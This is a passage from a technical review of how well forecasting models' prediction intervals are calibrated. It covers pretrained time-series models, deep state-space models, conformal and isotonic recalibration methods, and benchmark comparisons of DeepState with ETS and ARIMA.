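The first two models are almost equally accurate, but their coverage differs by 39 percentage points. The dropout intervals were at a disadvantage because, as Cohen and colleagues describe the procedure, the spread between runs reflects uncertainty about the network's weights but not the noise in the observations. Their own intervals are somewhat too wide. If the errors were normal, 98% coverage would mean the intervals were about 19% wider than necessary. The test used only one data set and one nominal level, and it was run on validation data, which may also have been used to decide when to stop training.

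In other measurements, some models' intervals cover too little and others' too much. In the climate comparison by Bansal and colleagues, described earlier, the coverage of 90% intervals ranged from 28% for a latent ODE to 97% for NCDSSM. *Latent-driven Imputation and Forecasting for partially observed Time Series (LIFTS)* (2026) reports that the coverage of its latent-variable model was closest to the nominal levels, though slightly too high at the lower ones. Coverage tended to be too low for two competing models, GP-VAE (a variational autoencoder with a random hidden path) and CSDI (a diffusion model).

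*MitoWorld* (2026) gets close to the nominal level by restricting the noise. The model predicts how images of a single cell will change, using a hidden state with a linear transition. If the matrix $R$ carries the starting state to a later time, the added noise has covariance

$$\Sigma = I - RR^{\top}$$

The transition adds more noise when it retains less of the starting state. In one dimension, with $R=0.8$, the noise has variance $1-0.8^2=0.36$, so a state that starts with variance 1 still has variance 1 after the transition. Nominal 90% intervals covered 89.7% of outcomes three hours ahead and 88.9% at the horizon just before cell division. At these horizons, they were 35% and 39% narrower than the intervals of a variant labelled "Free", whose coverage was too high. These figures are for individual coordinates of the hidden state, so they don't establish that intervals for quantities that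 biologists measure would be calibrated.

### Two studies of pretrained models

The largest calibration studies tested pretrained forecasting models. None of these models has a hidden state that evolves randomly, so the results apply to deep state-space models only by analogy.

Adler and colleagues tested five pretrained models (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong) on product reviews, shop sales, glucose, heart rate, crime and patents. The pooled calibration error was near or below 5 percentage points on every data set except patents, where every model was poorly calibrated. On reviews, sales and crime, it stayed near that level 64 steps ahead. They also subtracted observed from stated coverage for the central 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals to find the direction of the errors. All the models were over-confident on patents. On the other data sets, the pretrained models had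 no consistent bias, while ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each data set, were under-confident.

In a control experiment, Adler and colleagues simulated a first-order autoregression, which ARIMA can represent exactly. ARIMA's point forecasts were good, but it was less well calibrated than the pretrained models. With enough data, its intervals should have been almost exact, so the way the software fitted the model or produced the intervals may also explain part of ARIMA's under-confidence on real data.

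*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (November 2026), which defined the stricter calibration errors, covers 14 models and 55 data configurations. The table gives the average errors for six of the models.

| Model | Output | Pooled error | Horizon-averaged error | Quantile-conditioned error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | Density | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.123 |
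| TiRex | Quantiles | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| TabPFN-TS | Probabilities of bins | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.120 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Quantiles | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | Probabilities of bins | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| Sundial-Base | Generated paths | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

Across all 14 models, the horizon-averaged error was on average 40% larger than the pooled error, and it was larger for 98% of model and data set pairs. Sundial's nominal 80% interval covered only 40% of outcomes, which is consistent with its average error of about 20 percentage points at both the 10% and 90% quantiles.

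The two studies agree where they measure the same thing. In the November study, the pooled errors of Chronos-Bolt and TiRex are about 5 percentage points, consistent with Adler and colleagues' results, and TimesFM's is somewhat higher at 7. The more worrying results come from models that Adler and colleagues didn't test, such as Sundial and Chronos-T5, and from checks they didn't make. Their finding that pretrained models are well calibrated therefore holds for a particular group of models and for averages over the whole forecast period. It is less reassuring for a grid operator who needs a reliable interval for a specific hour, such as 6 p.m. tomorrow.

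The quantile-conditioned errors often follow the same pattern, with forecasts that are too extreme. On Seattle traffic speeds recorded every five minutes, Chronos-T5-Small was well calibrated on average. But when its predicted 90% quantile was in the lowest fifth of its values, which indicated congestion, 29% of speeds exceeded that quantile instead of the expected 10%. When the quantile was in the highest fifth, only 4% did. In both cases, traffic was closer to normal than predicted.

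The main results of both studies use levels from 10% to 90%, so they provide little evidence about 95% or 99% intervals. The November study extended the levels to 1% and 99% for four models. For Moirai-Base and Chronos-2, the average error at the 1% level was 1 percentage point, which is small in absolute terms but as large as the level itself. For Chronos-T5-Small and Sundial, it was 13 and 15 points, so outcomes that should have occurred once in a hundred forecasts occurred about once in seven.

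### A failure at the 95% level

Manokhin (2026) measured 95% intervals directly in *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools*, mainly those of DeepNPTS, which isn't a state-space model. Its network assigns a probability to each value in a recent window of the series and forecasts by sampling from those values. Rangapuram, Gasthaus and colleagues (2023) introduced the model in *Deep Non-Parametric Time Series Forecaster* and described its forecasts as calibrated.

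Manokhin compared it with simpler methods on the same six data sets. NPTS also draws from past values but uses a fixed rule that favours recent ones. Conformal Seasonal Pools (CSP), which also needs no training, mixes past values from the same point in the season with forecasts that add a past seasonal change to the latest seasonal value. In the table, a CRPS of 1 equals the median of the six methods compared.

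| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Relative CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| DeepNPTS | 66% | 1.26 |
| CSP | 89% | 0.92 |
| NPTS | 95% | 1.43 |

NPTS had perfect average coverage and the worst CRPS, much like the climatological forecaster in the section on calibration. DeepNPTS's intervals covered 66% of the steps on average. They covered 82% in the median forecast window but missed almost every step in the worst tenth of windows. The average understates that risk for anyone who depends on a whole day's forecast.

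Manokhin's results support only limited conclusions about DeepNPTS in general. Rangapuram and colleagues designed it to train one network across all the series in a data set, and they tuned its settings. Manokhin used ten series per data set, trained a new network on each and kept the settings fixed. The paper also reports that CSP's coverage is at least 95% on every data set, which is impossible if its mean coverage is 89%.

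DeepNPTS may fail because it can't predict a value outside the range in its window. In this test, the window was four times as long as the forecast horizon, or 96 hours for hourly data. If a series rises above everything in the window and stays there, the intervals miss at every step. Manokhin didn't test this explanation. NPTS has a similar restriction, but its intervals still cover 95% of actual values, perhaps because it draws from a longer history.

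### Intervals from classical models

Older evidence on classical methods mostly suggests that their intervals are too narrow. Manokhin cites a 2020 analysis by Grushka-Cockayne and Jose, which found that prediction intervals in M4, a forecasting competition with 100,000 series, commonly fell short of their nominal coverage. That finding covers many kinds of submissions, so it doesn't give separate figures for ETS and ARIMA. The 95% intervals from Cohen and colleagues' linear Gaussian model were also too narrow, with 85% coverage.

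In the wind-speed autoregression of Gneiting and colleagues, the 50% intervals contained too many of the observed values, but the 90% intervals did not. In the results of Adler and colleagues, ARIMA intervals contained too many across levels from 20% to 80%. Findings may disagree partly because of the choice of level, since a single model can be under-confident near the centre of its distribution and over-confident in the tails.

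### Causes that experiments have tested

A wrong noise distribution produces that combination. Adler and colleagues kept the main network of each pretrained model unchanged and trained new output stages that used a Gaussian, a Student's t, a mixture of several distributions or a set of quantiles. The last three had similar calibration errors. The Gaussian was consistently under-confident and had a larger error on most data sets. Because only the output stage changed, the experiment isolates the effect of the noise distribution unusually well.

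Gaussian intervals can be too wide even when the forecast variance is correct. If the errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rare large errors inflate the variance, which makes the intervals much too wide for ordinary days.

| Nominal level | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual coverage | 67% | 89% | 96% | 98% |

The 95% interval appears well calibrated only by coincidence. Outcomes fall outside the 99% interval twice as often as they should. Adler and colleagues measured the direction of the error only up to the 80% interval, so their finding of under-confidence applies only to the centre of the distribution.

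Many pretrained models forecast a block of steps at once, then feed their own forecasts back as input for the next block. Adler and colleagues varied the block length and compared continuing separately from each predicted quantile with continuing from random draws, as DeepAR does. Long forecasts were over-confident with both methods, and shorter blocks made the over-confidence worse. When the model continued from quantiles in blocks of 16 or 32 steps, stated coverage often exceeded actual coverage by more than 15 percentage points. Random draws gave better calibration at the same block length.

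Feeding back only the median is simpler still, but it makes later intervals too narrow, as the local-level example shows. The forecast variance in that example is $3+h$ at horizon $h$. Suppose a model forecasts six steps, then treats the six medians as real observations and continues. Its variance at the seventh step is 4 instead of the correct 10, so its 95% interval covers only 78% of outcomes. *TinyCast* (2026) describes a small pretrained model that works this way, whose 80% intervals covered 68% of outcomes over 97 benchmark configurations. The paper attributes the shortfall to the feedback. It supports this explanation with an argument rather than an experiment, but the explanation agrees with the experiments of Adler and colleagues.

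For totals over several steps, the dependence between steps also matters. Salinas and colleagues shuffled DeepAR's simulated values between paths at each step, which destroys this dependence but leaves the forecast for each individual step unchanged. The quantile loss at the 90% level for a longer span rose by 10%.

The number of simulated paths had little effect on calibration for the models in the November study. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* recomputed the calibration errors of three models with between 20 and 500 samples. The horizon-averaged error fell only from 0.165 to 0.158 for Sundial and from 0.125 to 0.118 for Chronos-T5-Small, so sampling error can't explain why these two models are so badly calibrated.

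That test used levels from 10% to 90%, however, and wide intervals need more paths. If a forecaster draws $S$ paths from the correct distribution, the outcome is equally likely to take any rank among them. It lies between the smallest and largest simulated values with probability

$$\frac{S-1}{S+1}$$

Even if the model is correct, the range between the lowest and highest of 20 simulated paths covers only 90.5% of outcomes on average at each time step, too few for a 95% interval. With 100 paths, the range covers 98%, which is enough.

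The same study compared short, medium and long forecasts on 21 configurations. As the average horizon grew from 49 to 737 steps, the horizon-averaged error rose from 0.073 to 0.144 and the error at the worst horizon from 0.130 to 0.297. The comparison establishes that long forecasts are less reliable, but it doesn't identify the reason, since feedback, accumulated model errors and changing conditions can all get worse as the horizon grows.

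A familiar explanation for narrow classical intervals is that the usual formulas treat estimated parameters as known. In the simplest case, independent normal observations with an unknown mean and variance, a 95% interval computed by plugging in the maximum-likelihood estimates covers 89% of new outcomes when there are 10 observations and 93% when there are 30. The shortfall soon becomes negligible as the sample grows, which agrees with Kitagawa's finding that parameter uncertainty hardly mattered in a series of 500 points. A model with many seasonal parameters needs more data before this happens.

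The evidence for neural networks is more limited. *Prediction Inference of Time Series with Standard ReLU Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares a simple quantile interval with one designed for small samples, which requires retraining the network on artificial data. The small-sample interval had better coverage, probably because retraining shows how much the forecasts depend on the particular data used for fitting. The test used an additive autoregressive model without a hidden state.

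*Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) compares several ways of representing uncertainty about a network's weights. At the 90% level, average coverage was off by 3.2 percentage points for the paper's own Bayesian network, 4.9 for Monte Carlo dropout and 6.1 for an ensemble of separately trained networks. The choice of method matters, but these figures don't measure how much calibration suffers when a model ignores weight uncertainty. DeepState and the other models in the earlier sections normally ignore it by treating one set of trained weights as certain.

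Approximate filtering adds another source of error. *Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering with Model Selection for Neural Dynamics* (2026) checked 95% intervals for the known firing rates of simulated neurons and found the stated uncertainty less meaningful when a method ignored its own approximation error. Variational training can also distort the learned noise variances, as the local-level calculation in an earlier section showed, but none of the coverage measurements above isolates that effect.

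### Causes that rest on argument

Of the explanations that still lack a controlled test, changed conditions are the most plausible. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) examined three pretrained models on four real data sets and found that coverage could be close to nominal on average but vary widely over time. For example, if forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 in calm periods and 2 in equally common volatile periods, intervals with a fixed half-width of 3.3 cover 95% of outcomes overall, but 99.9% in calm periods and 90% in volatile ones.

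In the November study, a correction fitted to randomly chosen forecast windows removed 67% of the pooled error, whereas one fitted only to the earliest windows removed 37%. The two should have done about equally well if calibration errors stayed the same over time, so the gap is indirect evidence that they change. Adler and colleagues leave the effect of changing conditions to future work, so there is no tested explanation for why every model is over-confident on patents.

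Another argument concerns the training objective. DeepState trains on one-step forecasts, with the filter correcting the state after each one. *Cheap and Deterministic Inference for Deep State-Space Models of Interacting Dynamical Systems* (2023) holds that such training isn't enough for reliable forecasts many steps ahead. Its model, built to predict the movements of cars and other traffic, instead maximises

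$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid \mathcal I)$$

where $\mathcal I$ contains only what is known when the forecast starts. The state then moves forward without corrections, as it does in use. This could help because, as the local-level example showed, understating the state noise does little harm one step ahead but much more at thirteen steps. An objective that includes long horizons penalises the mistake more heavily.

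When the model has the right form and plenty of data, both objectives lead to the correct parameters, so the choice matters mainly for models that are wrong in some way. The long-horizon objective is computed for each future step separately, so it doesn't reward the correct dependence between steps, and intervals for totals across steps may be poorly calibrated.

Jung and colleagues offer two further explanations for DeepState's weak results on shop sales. First, its network receives only covariates, and a data set may lack important ones, such as each shop's promotions. This would affect the intervals too, since the model can't widen them for a promotion missing from its inputs. Second, they suggest that forecasters pay too little attention to the choice of output distribution. The later experiment with Gaussian outputs supports this, although it used pretrained models. Nobody has yet repeated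 it with DeepState and measured the coverage.

Adler and colleagues suggest that pretrained models avoid the over-confidence common in image and text models because they are trained on the quantile loss, which rewards correct probabilities. But in the November study, Moirai, which is trained by maximum likelihood, is as well calibrated as the quantile models. Chronos-T5 is trained with a discrete version of the same likelihood and is much worse calibrated. Both losses reward the true distribution, so the difference must come from something else. It may arise because Chronos-T5 generates its forecasts one value at a time, but the study doesn't test this.

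## How can miscalibrated intervals be corrected?

Most corrections leave the trained model unchanged. They use a calibration set, made up of forecasts for periods outside the training data and their outcomes, to adjust later intervals. The methods differ in what they adjust and in what they assume about how the past resembles the future.

### Relabelling the quantiles

Suppose that only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below a model's 95% quantiles. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, propose treating that quantile as the 80% quantile from then on. To do this at every level, they compute the PIT value $F_t(y_t)$ of each outcome in the calibration set and count how many lie at or below each level $p$:

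$$R(p)=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{F_t(y_t)\le p\}$$

The corrected distribution function is $R(F(y))$. The corrected 90% quantile is the model's original $p$-quantile, where $p$ satisfies $R(p)=0.9$.

The map $R$ must never decrease, or the corrected quantiles would be out of order. Kuleshov and colleagues therefore recommend fitting it with isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the data in squared error. Where the raw values decrease, it replaces the out-of-order neighbours with their average.

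In the earlier example, the forecast is $\mathcal N(0,0.7^2)$ and outcomes follow $\mathcal N(0,1)$. $R(p)$ reaches 0.9 at $p=0.966$, so the model's 96.6% quantile, 1.28, is the correct 90% quantile. A corrected 95% interval runs from the model's 0.26% quantile to its 99.74% quantile. One hundred simulated paths are too few to estimate such extreme quantiles, and a few hundred calibration forecasts are too few to determine $R$ there.

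With enough independent data from a single distribution, the method calibrates every level on average. The median stays about as accurate, but the intervals of an overconfident model become wider. In tests by Kuleshov and colleagues on eight standard regression data sets, recalibration reduced the calibration error of a Bayesian neural network on all eight and that of a Bayesian linear regression on six. When they forecast daily sales of one grocery item in four shops, the original 90% intervals missed most outcomes, and the corrected ones contained about 90% of them. In a simulation, ordering stock from the corrected forecasts earned $61,690 per shop, 1.3% more than the best alternative.

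### One map for every horizon

A single map corrects the average coverage over all horizons, but it can leave errors that differ between horizons. Suppose a model's 90% quantile covers 96% of outcomes at one horizon and 84% at another. The pooled coverage is 90%, so the pooled error is zero, but the horizon-averaged error is 6 percentage points. The difference between the two errors is the horizon gap, $\Delta_H$.

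Moving to a higher quantile can repair the second horizon, but coverage at the first then stays at 96% or rises. Moving to a lower quantile has the opposite problem. Whatever the map does, one of the two horizons keeps an error of at least 6 points, so the average can't fall below 3. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves the general result. If pooled coverage changes continuously with the level, some map $g$ removes the pooled error entirely, but every map leaves

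$$\mathrm{PCE}^{g}_{\mathrm{avg}}\ge\frac{\Delta_H}{2}$$

Even the best map often can't reach the floor. If both forecasts in the example are Gaussian with the right median, the best map fully corrects the second horizon but raises coverage at the first to 98.8%, leaving an average error of 4.4 points. The theorem also covers the quantile-conditioned error, which compares coverage between high and low predictions. In some artificial cases, every map that removes the pooled error raises this stricter error by almost 0.5.

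The study then applied isotonic regression to 14 pretrained models on 42 data configurations. It fitted each recalibration map to the earliest 20% of forecast windows and tested it on the rest. For comparison, it also fitted maps to randomly chosen windows.

| Change in error | Earliest windows | Random windows |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | −37% | −67% |
| Horizon-averaged | −19% | −35% |
| Quantile-conditioned | −15% | −24% |

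The first column is the realistic case because a forecaster can't calibrate on future windows. Calibrating on the earliest windows widened the horizon gap by 24%. It removed the errors common to all horizons but left those that had cancelled between horizons.

The correction helped some models much more than others. It removed 51% to 62% of the pooled error of Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, which were poorly calibrated to begin with, but only 9% to 24% of the error of the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. On daily traffic speeds in Seattle, it raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%. On the hourly version of the data, where Moirai-Small's errors depend on the hour of day, the correction increased that model's horizon-averaged error from 0.105 to 0.117.

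A separate map for each horizon would avoid the floor, but it could be fitted to only one outcome per forecast window. Correcting value-dependent errors requires a map that takes the forecast as an input. The November study leaves both to future work and cites *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) as one possible approach.

The choice of method matters more in the tails. When the study fitted isotonic regression to levels between 10% and 90% and then applied it to the 99% quantile, the coverage error rose from 5 to 11 percentage points, because the fitted map is flat outside that range. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth two-parameter curve, reduced the error to 3 points. Once the fit included the 99% level, isotonic regression reduced the error to 2 points.

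### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can use past errors to put an interval around any forecast, even a single number. Suppose a forecaster has 99 absolute errors from periods outside the training data. Split conformal prediction sorts them and takes the 90th smallest as the half-width of a 90% interval.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 old errors and the new one is equally likely. The new error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The outcome falls inside the interval if that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. This holds even if the model is poor, but the intervals will then be wide.

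The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With any one set of 99 independent errors, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. The 90% is also an average over calm and volatile periods, because the basic method gives every interval the same width.

To let the width vary, the forecaster can divide each error by the model's forecast standard deviation before sorting. A state-space model's intervals then still widen with the horizon. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) also describes a version for models that output quantiles. Its score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the model's interval, counted as negative if the outcome is inside. Moving both ends outward by the 90th smallest score widens the interval if the model was overconfident. The correction can also be negative,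 which shrinks an interval that was too wide (*Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection*, 2026).

Time series break exchangeability in two ways. Conditions change, so recent errors may be larger than older ones. If the standard deviation of the errors has doubled since the calibration period, a nominal 90% interval covers only 59% of outcomes. Errors close together in time also resemble each other. In the local-level example, consecutive 13-step errors carry about a fifth as much information as independent ones, so the coverage obtained from 99 of them varies more than twice as much as the coverage obtained from 99 independent errors.

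A method can lose its coverage guarantee without losing much coverage. Manokhin cites proofs from 2024 and 2025 that the loss is limited when the dependence between observations fades as they get further apart in time, but also stresses that no conformal method guarantees coverage for every time series of finite length.

### EnbPI: errors from an ensemble

Split conformal prediction has to hold back data for calibration. Xu and Xie (2020), in *Conformal prediction for time series*, avoid this with EnbPI (ensemble batch prediction intervals), which works as follows:

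1. Train many copies of the model, each on a random resample of the training points. *Sequential Confidence Sets* uses 30.
2. For each training point, average the predictions of the copies that did not train on it, and record the error.
3. Forecast with the ensemble and add quantiles of the most recent errors. Xu and Xie choose the pair of quantiles that gives the narrowest interval at the nominal level.
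4. As outcomes arrive, add the new errors and drop the oldest, without retraining.

*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) summarises the guarantee that coverage approaches the nominal level as the sample grows, provided that the errors are stationary, their dependence fades fast enough, and the model comes close to the true relationship. The bound is loose for samples of ordinary size. Even for independent errors, one of its terms is $\sqrt{\log(16T)/T}$ with $T$ training points, which is about 10 percentage points at $T=1{,}000$.

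According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), EnbPI's intervals at any given time have the same width for all inputs, volatile or calm. A successor, SPCI, from *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022), addresses this, and Xu and Xie report that its intervals are narrower and more adaptive than EnbPI's. EnbPI's sliding window also can't repair an outdated model. If the dynamics change greatly, a short window can preserve coverage, but *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) warns that the intervals may become too wide. For a deep state-space model, training 30 copies may take too much compute for EnbPI to be an option anyway.

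### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès instead correct the intervals continually by feedback. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ the working rate that sets today's interval, and $\gamma$ a step size. After each outcome, the update is

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With a target of 0.1, a working rate of 0.1 and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate to $0.1+0.01(0.1-1)=0.091$. The next interval then uses the 90.9% quantile of past errors and is slightly wider. A hit raises the rate to 0.101 and narrows the next interval. Nine hits offset one miss, so the working rate settles only when misses make up a tenth of outcomes.

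The long-run guarantee requires no assumption about the data. If the working rate falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and can't miss, which pushes the rate up again. A similar limit applies at the top. Because the rate can't drift away, hits and misses must balance over time. If the working rate starts at the target, and the target is at most one half, the share of misses $m_T$ among the first $T$ forecasts satisfies

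$$|m_T-\alpha|\le\frac1T\left(1+\frac{1-\alpha}{\gamma}\right)$$

For the values above, the right-hand side is $91/T$. After 1,000 forecasts, the bound guarantees only that the miss rate is between about 1% and 19%. After 10,000, it guarantees that the miss rate is within one percentage point of the target.

A guarantee of long-run average coverage is also weak, because a forecaster could achieve 90% coverage by giving an infinite interval on nine days out of every ten and an empty one on the tenth. At longer horizons the method reacts with a delay, since the outcome of a 24-step forecast isn't known until 24 steps later.

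Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a step of 0.005 and a 90% target. They plotted coverage over two-year windows for four stocks on which fixed conformal intervals had clearly failed. The adaptive intervals' coverage stayed as close to 90% as it would if misses were independent, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès report good results on the other eight stocks.

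| Method | What it guarantees | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile relabelling | Calibration at all levels on average, given enough data | Independent cases from one distribution |
| Split conformal | Nominal coverage on average, even with few past errors | Exchangeable errors |
| EnbPI | Coverage that approaches the nominal level | Stationary errors, fading dependence, an accurate model |
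| Adaptive conformal | The target miss rate in the long run | No assumption about the data, but prompt outcomes |

### Training for calibration

Calibration can also be part of the training objective, for example by adding a multiple of the calibration error to the usual loss. Coverage counts jump from 0 to 1 and have no useful gradient, so the training code has to replace each jump with a steep smooth curve. A pooled penalty, like the pooled error it is based on, misses faults that cancel, and good calibration on the training data may not carry over to new data. The November study mentions training-time methods, such as the one in *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* (2024), but doesn't test them on pretrained forecasters.

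Tomar, Pathak and Chakraborty (2026), in *EngressionTS*, train on whole forecast paths instead. They add random noise to the network's inputs, generate two paths $\hat Y^{(1)}$ and $\hat Y^{(2)}$, and minimise the energy score:

$$\tfrac12\Big(\lVert\hat Y^{(1)}-Y\rVert+\lVert\hat Y^{(2)}-Y\rVert\Big)-\tfrac12\lVert\hat Y^{(1)}-\hat Y^{(2)}\rVert$$

Here $Y$ is the actual path. Because the energy score is strictly proper, training with this loss should in principle improve both the model's calibration and how well it captures the dependence between steps.

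Tomar and colleagues compared this loss with four alternatives in 11 networks, none of which were state-space models. On hourly electricity use, it gave the lowest CRPS in about 73% of cases, but its intervals covered less than 70% of outcomes in eight of the 11 networks. Intervals from conformalised quantile regression, the version of split conformal prediction for quantile models, covered between 77% and 82% of outcomes in ten of the networks.

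The paper gives 95% as the target coverage, but its quantile networks learned only the levels from 10% to 90%, so their conformalised intervals were probably 80% intervals. Judged against 80%, they were close to calibrated. The energy-score intervals were mostly too narrow whether the target was 80% or 95%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that they balance calibration and sharpness optimally. Even when the true distribution minimises the loss, a network trained on limited data may not find that distribution.

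### Intervals for a whole path

All the conformal intervals above cover one value at a time. If each of 24 hourly intervals has a 90% chance of containing its outcome and the errors are independent, the chance that all 24 do is 8%. An operator who must stay within limits all day needs a band that contains the whole path.

One conformal solution gives each past forecast window a single score, the largest standardised error anywhere along the path:

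$$s_i=\max_{h}\frac{|e_{i,h}|}{\sigma_h}$$

Here $e_{i,h}$ is the error at horizon $h$ in window $i$, and $\sigma_h$ is the model's standard deviation. With 99 past windows, the band at horizon $h$ is the forecast plus or minus $\sigma_h$ times the 90th smallest score. If the windows are exchangeable, the band contains the entire path with 90% probability. For independent Gaussian errors over 24 steps, it is about 1.7 times as wide as separate 90% intervals for each step, and it is narrower if the errors are correlated. The method needs a long history because each window supplies one score instead of 24 errors.

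*A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) describes JANET, a conformal method for building joint prediction regions. Its developers tested it on autoregressions and LSTMs, but Xie and colleagues found no evaluation of it on pretrained models. Because a joint region doesn't give an interval for the day's total, a forecaster who needs one should compute past errors of the total and apply split conformal prediction to them.

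### When the simulated paths stay uncorrected

Planners use simulated paths to compute totals, peaks and the chance of running out of stock, but correcting the interval at each step doesn't change the paths.

Take the local-level example and suppose the forecaster sets the state-noise variance at 0.5 instead of 1. An ideal correction at each horizon restores 95% coverage to every single-step interval. The coverage of a 95% interval for the total of the next 24 values still depends on how the forecaster computes it:

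| Interval for the 24-step total | Coverage |
|---|---|
| From the original simulated paths | 85% |
| From adding up the ends of the corrected intervals | 98% |
| From paths with corrected values at each step | 94% |

The first interval still has the original fault. The second is too wide because it is built as if all 24 values reach the ends of their intervals together. For the third, the forecaster finds each simulated value's quantile level in the model's distribution for that step, then replaces the value with the corrected quantile at that level. For example, a value at the model's 80% quantile moves to the corrected 80% quantile, so a path that was high stays high. This corrects the spread at each step but keeps the model's dependence between steps, which is slightly too weak here.

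A model that supplies only a separate distribution for each step has no dependence between steps to preserve. Xie and colleagues describe a method by Baron and others (2025) that adds this dependence afterwards with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. The main version sets the copula's correlations from the autocorrelation of the recent series.

The correction also doesn't fix the model's estimate of the hidden state. In the example, the Kalman gain is 0.39 instead of 0.5, so the estimated level responds too slowly to new observations. This raises the one-step error variance by only 2%, but the stated uncertainty about the level remains too small. The correction may also fail after a run of missing readings, when state noise makes up a larger share of the forecast variance than it did in the calibration set.

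In a linear Gaussian model, the forecaster can sometimes correct the model's variances directly. Multiplying the variances of the state noise, the observation noise and the initial state by the same number leaves the Kalman gain unchanged and multiplies every forecast variance by that number. If the model's forecast variances are wrong by the same factor at every horizon, this corrects the intervals, the paths and the uncertainty about the state together. In the example, the factor needed is 1.24 at the first step and 1.83 at the twenty-fourth. A factor that grows with the horizon suggests that the state noise is too small relative to the observation noise, so the forecaster should re-estimate the two separately.

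## Do deep state-space models beat classical state-space methods?

The corrections in the previous section change the width of the intervals but do little to improve accuracy, so the choice of model still matters. In papers from 2018 to 2022, deep state-space models usually scored better than exponential smoothing (ETS) and ARIMA on large collections of hourly series. They had no consistent advantage on monthly and quarterly data, exchange rates or single series. In several of the hourly comparisons, the classical methods had less information than the deep models.

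### Data sets and protocols

Most of the comparisons use the same few public data sets.

| Data set | Content | Series | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Consumption of individual customers | 370 | Hourly |
| Traffic | Occupancy of freeway lanes around San Francisco, from 0 to 1 | 963 | Hourly |
| Solar | Output of power stations in one US state | 137 | Hourly |
| M4-Hourly | Hourly part of the M4 forecasting competition | 414 | Hourly |
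| Exchange rates | Eight currencies | 8 | Business days |
| Wikipedia | Page views | 2,000 or 10,000 | Daily |
| Tourism | Tourism demand | 366 and 427 | Monthly and quarterly |
| Parts | Demand for spare car parts | 1,046 | Monthly |

Datasets with the same name can contain different data. *K²VAE* (2025), which introduces a model with a Kalman filter inside a variational autoencoder, uses two versions of the electricity data, one with 370 series and one with 321. It also uses two versions of the traffic data, with 963 and 862 lanes, and *Interpretable Latent Variables in Deep State Space Models* (2022) uses a third with 440.

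The tests also differ. Rangapuram and colleagues trained on two, three or four weeks of hourly data and forecast the next seven days. Li and colleagues trained on everything except the last four weeks and forecast those one week at a time. Kurle and colleagues made either seven one-day forecasts or one week-long forecast, and the longest forecasts in *K²VAE* cover 720 hours. The scores are also on different scales. On electricity, DeepAR has a median quantile loss of 0.125 in one paper, a CRPS of 0.60 in another and 0.057 in a third, and a CRPS-Sum of 0.023 in a fourth. Scores can therefore be compared only within the same experiment.

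### DeepState against ETS and ARIMA

Rangapuram and colleagues double the quantile loss and divide it by the total of the observed values. At the median, this gives the sum of the absolute errors as a share of the total, so a loss of 0.087 on electricity means the absolute errors add up to 8.7% of consumption. The table gives the loss at the median, then at the 90% quantile.

| Data | ETS | ARIMA | DeepAR | DeepState |
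|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 2 weeks of training | 0.121 / 0.101 | 0.283 / 0.109 | 0.153 / 0.147 | 0.087 / 0.050 |
| Electricity, 4 weeks | 0.130 / 0.110 | 0.300 / 0.110 | 0.125 / 0.080 | 0.085 / 0.057 |
| Traffic, 2 weeks | 0.621 / 0.650 | 0.492 / 0.280 | 0.177 / 0.153 | 0.168 / 0.117 |
| Traffic, 4 weeks | 0.532 / 0.600 | 0.501 / 0.298 | 0.219 / 0.138 | 0.168 / 0.114 |
| M4-Hourly | 0.054 / 0.027 | 0.052 / 0.035 | 0.090 / 0.030 | 0.044 / 0.027 |
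| Parts | 1.639 / 1.009 | 1.644 / 1.066 | 1.273 / 1.086 | 1.470 / 0.935 |
| Tourism, quarterly | 0.105 / 0.055 | 0.124 / 0.062 | 0.110 / 0.062 | 0.098 / 0.047 |
| Tourism, monthly | 0.093 / 0.054 | 0.100 / 0.058 | 0.107 / 0.059 | 0.138 / 0.067 |

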